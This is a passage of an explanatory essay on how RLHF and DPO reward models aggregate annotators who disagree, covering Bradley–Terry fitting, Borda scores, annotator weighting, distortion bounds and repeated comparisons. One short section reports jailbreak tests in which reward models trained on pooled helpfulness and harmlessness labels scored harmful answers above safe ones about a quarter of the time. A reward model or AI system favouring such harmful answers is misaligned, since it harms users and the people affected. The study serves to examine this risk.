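−log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))).

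The system's own probabilities replace the separate scorer, but the choice model is the same and still has no input for who made each choice.

The first of these equations shows what can happen to a response that a minority prefers. Suppose the starting system gives A and B equally often, 70% of annotators choose A, and β is 1. The trained system will then give A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. Ordinary RLHF has the same optimum if it uses the same penalty. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they didn't need the penalty at all.

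The Bradley–Terry model is still the default in published research. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls it "standard in RLHF". Of the seven methods in Raheja and Pochhi's comparison, four use it, including ordinary RLHF and DPO. The other three change the formula, and one needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, but none gives different annotators different utilities. These papers are weaker evidence about the newest commercial systems, which companies may not train the way researchers describe.

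### Voting, filtering and pooling

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, which let them cover more comparisons for the same effort but left no record of whether a second labeller would have disagreed.

When developers do collect several labels, they commonly keep only the majority's choice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). This makes opinion look more united than it is. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a random panel of three will vote for A 78% of the time, and a panel of five 84%. A reward model trained on the panels' verdicts would estimate a reward gap between A and B of 1.29 or 1.64 instead of 0.85. Larger panels exaggerate the gap further, so collecting more labels this way makes the minority view harder to detect.

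Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual label, then tested both on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. In one dataset, the first model gave its preferred response an average 66% chance of winning, and the second gave 58%.

Developers may also remove contested items. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of about 10,000 samples left out those with high disagreement, and that the version with all annotations has about 12,000 pairs. A reward model trained on the smaller version learns only from questions on which people mostly agreed, but it still has to score responses to contested ones.

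Some filtering happens earlier, when developers choose the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues selected theirs partly for agreeing with researchers, and Stiennon and colleagues fired the lowest performers. Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing labels from annotators with low agreement rates, but this didn't improve the reward model. Labels that annotators felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but still useful. If disagreement were mostly noise, filtering would probably have helped more.

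Bai and colleagues left out the choices that crowdworkers marked as their weakest preferences. The crowdworkers were nearly indifferent in many of these cases, so the remaining choices make them look more decisive than they were.

Pooling keeps every label as a separate training example but ignores who gave it. This is fairer to the minority than a majority vote, since 30% of the votes remain 30% of the data. But Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained this way scored contested pairs much like pairs that annotators agreed on. They traced most of the disagreements to individual tastes and unclear prompts, and concluded that standard methods wrongly treat dissent as noise.

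### Weighting annotators by reliability

If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can estimate how much each annotator's choices should count. A common formula gives annotator k a number γ_k:

P(i over j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)).

The scores s are the same for all annotators, and γ_k determines how closely annotator k follows them. If A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, an annotator with a γ of 2 picks A 84% of the time, one with a γ of 1 picks A 70% of the time, and one with a γ of 0 picks at random. An annotator with a γ of −1 picks A 30% of the time, so they usually prefer the response with the lower score.

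An older method, Crowd-BT, instead estimates the probability that each annotator reports the answer the shared scores imply rather than its opposite. Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance uses the same formula, with that probability fixed at 95% for every annotator.

To see what γ does to sincere disagreement, suppose ten equally careful annotators compare brief answers with detailed ones. Seven choose the brief answer 90% of the time, and three choose the detailed answer 90% of the time.

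Pooling the ten annotators' choices gives brief answers 66% of the votes and a gap of 0.66. The weighted model fits better, with a γ of 1 for the seven who usually chose brief answers, a γ of −1 for the three who usually didn't, and a gap of 2.20. We would get the same gap if all ten had chosen the brief answer 90% of the time.

The dissenters' γ becomes negative because the model can't fit their choices any other way. With a γ of 0, it predicts that each of them will choose the brief answer half the time. They do so 10% of the time, so lowering γ improves the fit until γ reaches −1. At that point, the probability that a dissenter picks the detailed answer is σ(s_brief − s_detailed), which rises with the score of the brief answer. Each time one of the three chooses a detailed answer, fitting the model to that choice therefore raises the brief answer's score relative to the detailed one's.

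The data don't determine which side is reversed. Swapping the sign of every γ and every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the three could equally well be the reliable ones. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) settles this by starting with equal trust in every rater, which lets the larger side set the direction. In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who gave reversed answers, but never found it with one reliable rater and three reversed ones.

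In the model that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, γ measures how well a judge's scores line up with the average of all the judges' scores. They consider a negative γ unlikely, and describe a judge who has one as "anti-aligned" with the consensus or possibly malicious. But the judge's motives or competence can't be inferred from the sign of γ.

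In one example, the dissenter is right. A coding expert prefers a terse but correct program to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two generalists prefer the polished one. The correct program wins only 31% of the pooled choices, and collecting more choices from the same judges makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Yu and colleagues add a second term to the formula to represent lasting differences between judges, which preserves the expert's ranking alongside the consensus.

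A more cautious option is to allow only positive values of γ, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*. The model then can't reverse anybody's choices. In the example with brief and detailed answers, however, the three dissenters' γ would shrink towards zero, so their choices would have little effect and the gap would again approach 2.20.

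The case for weighting annotators is that some are careless or malicious. Bai and colleagues banned a few crowdworkers for very poor work, and it would be strange to give someone who clicks at random the same influence as someone who reads both responses. Xie and colleagues proved that when there is a true score and raters differ in reliability, estimating each rater's reliability recovers the score more efficiently than treating all raters alike. In one of their examples, couriers judge how difficult a delivery route is. A novice may misjudge the route, but the physical effort it takes is a fact that a wearable device could measure.

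Reversing choices can also work well when there is a known goal. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a sweeping task with four simulated raters, one of which always gave reversed answers. The robot almost never succeeded with equal weights, but succeeded about 85% of the time with signed weights. A consistently wrong rater is as informative as a consistently right one once the method can distinguish them.

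Both results assume a right answer that exists independently of the raters. Xie and colleagues limit their method to judgments of this kind and exclude the satisfaction of individual preferences. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately hold different values, reversing a dissenter's choices "could override valid preferences". γ doesn't show whether this is happening, because an annotator who sincerely prefers detailed answers and one who deliberately reverses every answer can make the same choices and get the same γ.

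## What does a single reward learn when annotators want different things?

The standard reward model gives each response a single score, so when annotators want different things, the scores must combine their wishes somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, income or reading of the instructions. They prove that with hidden context, the reward ranks responses by their Borda scores, the average share of comparisons each one wins against the others.

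### Why the reward follows the Borda score

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that there are unlimited data, and that each response can have any score. The proof then rests on the reason why total wins are enough for the Bradley–Terry model: the best scores make expected wins equal actual wins, so a response that wins more must have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also let each response play itself and win half the time. This leaves the order alone, but their figures differ slightly from those below.)

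Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that their model had generated the choices, as Halpern and colleagues note. The proof does not require this assumption, so it holds whether the annotators are wavering, disagreeing permanently or choosing at random.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and every annotator always chooses the response they prefer.

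| Response | Share won against the others | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 | 0 |

The reward ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to either rival. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A in 58% of comparisons, but B actually wins 40%. Three rewards on a single scale can't reproduce all three percentages, so the best fit matches only the win totals.

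A response's Borda score is the average, across annotators, of the share of other responses that each annotator ranks below it. B gets 0.5 from each majority annotator and 1 from each minority annotator, so its score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A gets 1 from each majority annotator and 0 from each minority annotator, so it scores 0.6 and loses to B.

There is a reasonable case for B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score favours broadly acceptable responses, and they also give the classic complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. However, B's advantage also depends on C.

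### The order depends on what else the annotators see

If we remove C without changing anyone's preference between A and B, A beats B by 60% to 40% and its reward is higher by 0.41.

This can make a large difference to the trained system. Suppose the starting system gives A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.1, as in the previous section's example. The trained system will then give B about 21 times as often as A if the data include C, but A about 58 times as often as B if they don't.

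Sampling C less often, without removing it, can be enough to reverse the order of A and B. In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, developers may sample some responses more often than others, and each opponent counts in proportion to how often it comes up. If C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, B's score minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1, so B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and A comes first if C makes up less.

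That share may be rather arbitrary. AI systems often give the same answer in different words, so C may appear in five paraphrases and A in only one. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the possible answers as the items being compared. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each answer, then varied how often the answers would be compared with each other. The Borda order could change for 306 questions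 (20%), and the top answer for 136. This is evidence that realistic differences between groups are large enough to matter. But I wouldn't apply the 20% figure to chatbots, because somebody who says they are "not at all likely" to buy an electric car is describing themselves, not choosing the better of two responses.

Combining labels by majority vote, which looks like data cleaning, also changes the result. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, A wins both of its comparisons and replaces B in first place. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many rivals they beat by a majority.

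Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can exploit the Borda rule too. If everyone in the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's score would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 and A would win.

### A large majority is not a large benefit

So far the example has included only rankings. The two populations below have the same rankings, and so make the same choices, but their preferences differ in strength.

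| Response | Majority cares more: utilities (60% / 40%) | Average | Minority cares more: utilities (60% / 40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 0 | 6.0 | 2 / 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 / 2 | 1.4 | 1 / 10 | 4.6 |
| C | 0 / 1 | 0.4 | 0 / 9 | 3.6 |

A has the highest average utility in one population and the lowest in the other. The fitted rewards are 1.24, 1.55 and 0 in both. (The averages also assume that one person's 10 is worth as much as another's, which choices can't establish either.)

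Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. In their proof, everyone values one option at 0. In one population, half the people value the other option at 3 and half at −1; in another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Choices split evenly in both populations, but the second option's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second. Any method must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

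A single wavering judge who picks A 90% of the time presumably sees a bigger difference between the options than one who picks it 60% of the time. But when people have settled preferences, a 90% share for A measures only how many of them prefer it, so it is a mistake to treat the size of the majority as the size of the benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 50. Including it raises average utility by 9.2, but a reward model trained on the users' choices would score leaving it out 1.39 higher. But they also warn that catering to the people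 with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward does rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. These assumptions are close to Thurstone's Case V, in which every item has the same dispersion. The result holds whether the departures are passing errors or lasting tastes. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition because the grant's value varies far more between students than the value of ordinary advice does.

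Siththaranjan and colleagues also pooled two conflicting aims from a real dataset. They trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, in which annotators had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched human choices on helpfulness |
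|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

With both kinds of label, the reward model preferred the harmful answer about a quarter of the time. The original data had not hidden the context well, because harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels and a reward model could learn a different standard for each kind of prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. The result is good evidence that pooling conflicting aims can do harm, but it is a weak test of the Borda theorem, because almost any kind of averaging would give a figure between 4% and 52%.

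### Would wavering annotators help?

If annotators waver, their choices contain some information about how strongly they feel. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person with a utility gap of 1 between two options picks their favourite 73% of the time, and a person with a gap of 5 picks it 99% of the time. Because 99% is only about twice as far from 50% as 73% is, the second person has only about twice the influence on the pooled result despite caring five times as much.

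Shirali and colleagues proved that the order of average utilities still cannot be learned from anonymous data when each type of annotator follows a continuous choice formula such as Bradley–Terry. In one of their examples, a third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score, winning just 50.3% of their comparisons. They would win 67% if annotators always chose the summary they preferred.

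They found a way round the problem when one annotator of every type judges every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, each annotator's odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power of that annotator's utility gap. If the annotators choose independently, the odds that all of them choose A, rather than all choosing B, are the product of their individual odds:

e^(gap 1) × e^(gap 2) × e^(gap 3) = e^(gap 1 + gap 2 + gap 3).

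The unanimous verdicts therefore give the total of the gaps, and so the average. Shirali and colleagues tested this on chatbot responses with three simulated types of annotator who preferred different lengths. Their reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for the ordinary method.

This method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains the AI system directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, must also discard these pairs to recover the average reliably. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids discarding them. The unanimity method also works only if annotators waver in the way the formula describes. If two types firmly disagreed about a pair, they would never reach a unanimous verdict on it, and the method would learn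 nothing about it.

### How much average utility can this cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion, a term from social choice theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

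Their bounds assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula,

P(i over j) = σ(k(u_i − u_j)),

where k says how reliably people choose what they prefer. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

If people pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

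A small minority with a lot at stake produces this loss. Suppose 2.3% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With k at 4.6, the minority's nearly unanimous votes for A offset the majority's slight tendency to vote against it, and every pair splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.023, while every other response averages just under 0.01. With many responses to choose from, a method given only these even splits has almost no chance of finding A.

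Gölz and colleagues proved that without a penalty for drifting from the starting system, RLHF's distortion is higher than this minimum but no higher than its square, which is about 5.5 in the example. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. In their construction, most people love a response C that the starting system almost never gives. The limit keeps C rare, so the choice is between A and B, but nearly all the comparisons are between one of them and C. Almost everyone slightly prefers A to B, while a tiny minority loves B. That minority gives B more wins against C than A gets, so RLHF chooses B. This construction requires annotators to see responses very different from those the starting system produces. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when the two sets of responses match.

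The same paper also shows that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum, with or without the limit. Instead of learning a reward, this method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in a comparison. It can handle majority cycles, and in the three-response example it always chooses A, whether or not C is included. But in the population where the minority cares more, A has the lowest average utility, at 1.2 against B's 4.6. The guarantee doesn't cover that case because the annotators there never waver in their choices, which makes k infinite.

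*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap, by letting the system respond differently to different groups. The paper tests this by simulating one comparison from each person's ratings of four coffees. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to.

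As Brodkey and colleagues note, the bound approaches 1, meaning no loss, as k approaches zero. When people choose almost at random, their win rates are nearly linear in their utility gaps, so averaging win rates across people also averages their utility gaps. When people always choose what they prefer, comparisons contain no information about how much they prefer it. Pooled comparisons therefore measure average utility best when the noise reading best describes each person's answers.

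### Can the reward contradict everybody?

The Borda score at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, everyone ranks more responses below A than below B, so A has the higher score. But the theorem assumes that each response can have any score, while a real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that, in this case, Bradley–Terry and many similar methods can rank B above A even if every annotator prefers A.

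Their example uses two features, x and y. One group values a response at x + y and the other at −x. Three responses have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the groups rank them in opposite orders. All three pairs split the same way, so the best fit spaces the rewards evenly. If the first group is the majority, a reward based on x alone gives this spacing, because the values of x are 2, 1 and 0. A near-duplicate of the last response has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups value it 0.01 more highly than the original, but its x is lower, so its reward is lower. (The full proof gives every response a near-duplicate, which keeps the best fit almost unchanged.) Fitting the large disagreements well therefore makes the model misrank a pair on which both groups agree.

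Ge and colleagues considered a second requirement: if a ranking matches the majority preference on every pair, the reward should produce that ranking. Bradley–Terry can fail this requirement even when its scores are unrestricted, as in the three-response example, where it put B above A. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for linear rewards that meets both requirements.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width if their weights are bounded. They also showed that unanimity holds for linear rewards when comparisons point evenly in all directions and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair, but the reward could still contradict a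 ranking that majorities supported. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) introduces a method for linear rewards that violates unanimity and contradicts majority-supported rankings less often than Bradley–Terry does.

These failures seem less worrying to me than the dependence on C. Halpern and colleagues concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, and the proofs use responses chosen to defeat a given type of model, so they don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary text. Hollender and Kraiczy have a good reply, which is to think of the voters as a few written principles instead of many people. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it would be strange to give it a lower reward.

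### Is Bradley–Terry only a fitting device?

A developer could accept all of this and still defend the formula as a convenient way to turn comparisons into scores, without believing that annotators share a hidden utility and waver around it. On this view, the scores are useful if they rank better responses higher. Sun, Shen and Ton similarly argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to get the order right for later training, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do.

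The defence is right that disagreement need not be treated as noise. The Borda theorem supports this point, because it guarantees a definite order whatever produced the choices. If a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order matters.

The fitted scores can reproduce the order of the true reward if annotators share one. When annotators want different things, there is no single true reward, and the scores follow the Borda order for whichever responses the developer happened to sample. This is a voting rule and needs to be defended as one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about the logistic formula, and adds that DPO replaces the explicit reward model "not with a theory of whose preferences count". One could defend B as a compromise that nobody hates, but it is harder to defend a rule that switches from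 B to A when C's share of the sample falls from 21% to 19%.

Ordinary RLHF also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, not just their order. Doubling every reward in the three-response example preserves the order, but with β at 0.1 it changes the trained system's preference for B over A from 21:1 to about 450:1. A developer can tune β to get a sensible overall scale, but other order-preserving transformations stretch some gaps and shrink others, and no single β can undo that. The sizes of the gaps therefore need a justification. The obvious one is that they estimate how much better one response is for somebody, but anyone who defends the reward as a fitting device has already given that up.

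A developer who takes this position therefore can't describe the reward as what users want, or a higher average reward as a gain in their welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn system designers against treating learned utilities as expected utilities. Shirali and colleagues go further and say that even a policy trained on a correctly estimated average is "a functional tool for decision-making" and shouldn't represent people's collective interests.

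## Can comparison data tell noise from lasting disagreement?

If annotators waver around shared values, the noise reading is roughly right and a reward model's scores estimate those values, but if annotators have lasting, different preferences, the scores only aggregate them, as a vote does. Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly how much a set of choices can show about which case holds, and which extra questions would decide it. Their proof doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry formula, or even that people have utilities.

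### Three numbers for one comparison

In a single comparison between A and B, a preference for A counts as +1, a preference for B as −1, and no strict preference as 0. A person's preference may vary from one occasion to another, so each person has an average score, m, and a probability, a, of having no strict preference. Someone who always prefers A has m = 1. Someone who prefers A seven times in ten and B the other three has m = 0.4. Someone who never has a strict preference has m = 0 and a = 1.

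Three numbers then describe the group:

- μ, the average direction, is the average of m over everyone.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of m between people.
- α is the average of a, or the share of occasions on which people have no strict preference.

τ is zero if everyone has the same m, however much each person wavers. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the group always prefers A and the other half always prefers B.

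The model assumes that people without a preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. Their choices split evenly between A and B on average, so the share of all choices for A is (1 + μ)/2, or 70% when μ is 0.4. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so if every answer comes from a different anonymous person, we can learn only μ from the answers.

### Every group that fits the same data

Once μ is known, τ and α can still take any values from zero up to these limits:

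α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The first half of the proof shows that no group can exceed the limits. A person who has no preference on a share a of occasions can prefer A or B only on the remaining 1 − a, so |m| is at most 1 − a. Averaging over everyone gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α, which is the first limit. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is the average of m² minus μ², so it is at most 1 − α − μ².

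The second half shows that some group exists for every combination within the limits. If everyone has the same m and the same a, τ is zero. τ is largest when the group has three kinds of people who never change: some always prefer A, some always prefer B, and a share α never have a preference. Every m² is then 1 or 0, and the average m² is 1 − α. Mixing these two populations gives any τ in between. Both have the same μ and α, so the mixture does too, and its τ rises steadily with the share of the second population.

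When μ is 0.4, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. On a graph, these values fill a four-sided shape. Three of its corners represent the groups from the first section: the wavering group (τ = 0, α = 0), the split group (τ = 0.84, α = 0) and the guessing group (τ = 0.24, α = 0.6). The fourth corner (τ = 0, α = 0.6) represents what I'll call the on-and-off group, in which everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the other 60%.

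Suppose an analyst has to decide whether a 70% result came from the wavering group or the split group, and plans to average the answers if the group is wavering and personalise if it is split. The data look the same in both cases, so any rule will classify the two groups as split equally often. A rule that does so 20% of the time will be wrong about the wavering group 20% of the time and about the split group 80% of the time. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%, whatever the rule and however large the sample.

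### Asking the same person twice

Asking some people the same question again makes it possible to tell noise from lasting disagreement. If each choice is recorded as +1 for A or −1 for B, the product of two choices is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The chance that they differ is therefore (1 − average product)/2.

For two different people, the choices are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². For one person asked twice, both choices average that person's m. If they are otherwise independent, their average product is m², and over the whole group this comes to μ² + τ. Therefore

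- two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2,
- one person's two answers differ with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2,
- and the first probability minus the second is τ/2.

In all three groups from the first section, two people disagree 42% of the time, because 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

In the wavering group, two answers from the same person differ 42% of the time, as often as answers from two different people, so τ is 0.

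In the split group, nobody's answers differ. The gap is 0.42 and τ is 0.84.

In the guessing group, the 40 people who want A never change their answer and each of the 60 guessers changes half the time, so answers change 30% of the time overall. Two people in the group disagree 42% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.12 and a τ of 0.24. About 29% of the disagreement between people (12 points out of 42) is persistent.

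This doesn't take a huge experiment. If 200 people answer twice, the standard error on a self-disagreement rate of 42% is about 3.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 42% from 30%.

AI developers have a harder problem, because they have many prompts and few labels for each. This makes estimates for a single comparison poor, and the obvious way to calculate τ gives an answer that is too low on average. With only five anonymous labels and a μ of 0.4, Saravanan and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall of 0.17, though they provide a correction. If a developer only wants the average τ for a dataset, three labels per comparison are enough, two from one annotator and one from another. Averaged over many comparisons, the difference between how often the two annotators disagree and how often the first disagrees with themselves is half the average τ, even if the τ of each comparison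 is unknown.

To tell noise from lasting disagreement, analysts need a dataset that records which labels came from the same person, and they have to use that information sensibly. The model in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) uses it only to estimate how often each annotator reverses a single true preference. Like the reliability weights described earlier, the model could therefore treat a minority's consistent disagreement as a high error rate.

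### Letting people say "neither"

Repeated comparisons don't determine α. A self-disagreement rate of 30% fits the guessing group, but it also fits a group in which everyone always has a preference, half the people prefer A about 94% of the time, and the other half prefer it about 46% of the time. Both groups have a τ of 0.24, but the second has an α of 0.

Researchers can find α by giving people a "no preference" button and counting how many press it. The share who choose A minus the share who choose B then gives μ, without any assumption about how people guess. But the responses still don't determine τ, as the four corner groups show.

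| Group | τ | α | One person's two forced choices differ | Answers with a "no preference" button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 0 | 0 | 42% | 70% A, 30% B |
| Split | 0.84 | 0 | 0% | 70% A, 30% B |
| Guessing | 0.24 | 0.6 | 30% | 40% A, 60% neither |
| On-and-off | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 40% A, 60% neither |

Repeated comparisons and the button together can distinguish all four groups. Repeated comparisons alone can't separate the wavering group from the on-and-off group, and the button alone can't separate wavering from split, or guessing from on-and-off.

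The Vienna students from the first section had such a button. Their answers about Milan and Barcelona give an α of 0.22 and a μ of 0.09 in Barcelona's favour, but are compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.77. We therefore can't tell from these answers whether the 236 students who named a city were all certain or could each have named the other one the following week.

Asking twice with the abstain button available would reveal slightly more, including whether the same people abstain each time. In the guessing group, 60% would abstain both times, compared with only 36% in the on-and-off group.

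Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, which they generated from the same model. They created three kinds of comparison, for which the right response was to average, to personalise, or to ask more questions. All three had matching forced-choice results, so forced choices alone did little better than chance at telling them apart. Only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three. The simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to abstain for each comparison, alongside 512 ordinary labels. But the paper's mathematical guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% confidence about even one such comparison.

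People may also press a single "no preference" button because they think the two answers are equally good, find them impossible to compare, or refuse to judge. Separate buttons would distinguish these reasons. The calculation assumes that adding a button doesn't change what people think, and I'm not sure this assumption is harmless. People with a slight preference for A might press "no preference" to save effort, which would make α too high.

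### Can the data reveal types of annotator?

We can know that a group disagrees persistently without knowing who wants what. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) try to recover the whole mix of preferences in a population. In their model, each response has a list of features, such as relevance and style, and each person gives each feature a weight. The weighted sum of a response's features is its utility to that person, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the utilities of two responses into the probability that the person chooses one over the other.

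If each person makes one choice between two responses, the mix of weights can't be recovered. Suppose half the annotators give detailed, medium and brief answers utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. The first half choose the detailed answer over the medium one 88% of the time and the second half 12% of the time, which averages to 50%. Because the two halves are mirror images, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would in a population that didn't care about length.

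If each person instead picks the best of all three answers, the medium answer gets 33% of the choices in the indifferent population but 12% in the divided one, where each half picks it 12% of the time. It does badly in the divided population because it is hardly anybody's favourite, which could not be seen in the 50–50 results.

Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem that the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. The theorem shows that one choice per person, from three or more options, is enough to recover the mix of weights, given unlimited people. It requires that the features vary freely enough, that people's weights are unrelated to which responses they see, and that extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

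Chidambaram and colleagues also show that two-way choices are enough to determine a person's weights if that person makes many varied ones. The log-odds of each choice give one equation, and a person with ten weights needs ten independent equations. A reward model with thousands of features would therefore need thousands of different comparisons from each person. Real data would require even more choices, because the proof treats each person's choice probabilities as known, and a single choice doesn't reveal a probability. Still, the result means that two-way choices fail only when each person supplies too few of them. Raheja and Pochhi's survey leaves out this condition when it calls rankings of three or more responses "necessary".

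Three-way choices cannot replace repeated choices by the same person. If each person chooses only once, annotators whose tastes change from day to day can give the same results as a divided population, as the Debussy and Beethoven example showed. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's weights stay fixed and only the leftover noise changes between occasions. Three-way choices can therefore show how varied preferences are, but that these preferences last is an assumption. Saravanan and colleagues sensibly suggest using repeats to establish that disagreement persists, then richer choices to reveal its structure.

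| Answers from each person | What they determine | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice between two | μ | People without a preference guess evenly |
| The same forced choice twice | μ and τ | As above, and the two answers are independent apart from the person's stable tendencies |
| One choice between two, with "no preference" allowed | μ and α | The button doesn't change people's preferences |
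| One choice from three | The mix of weights | Each person has fixed weights and follows Luce's formula |
| Many varied forced choices between two | That person's weights | Each person has fixed weights and follows Bradley–Terry |

Chidambaram and colleagues compared two-way and three-way choices using three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases describing behaviour, and an algorithm tried to sort the users into types and train a model for each type. With two-way choices, the best models for the two opposite personalities predicted their preferences 52% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58%. Models trained on a large dataset with the personalities labelled reached 76% and 77%, so evidently the types can be recoverable from unlimited data and still be hard to recover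 in practice.

### What the pooled choices do determine

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that ordinary comparison data still determine how often each response beats each other response it was compared with, for a given prompt, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is right. This is μ again, for every compared pair.

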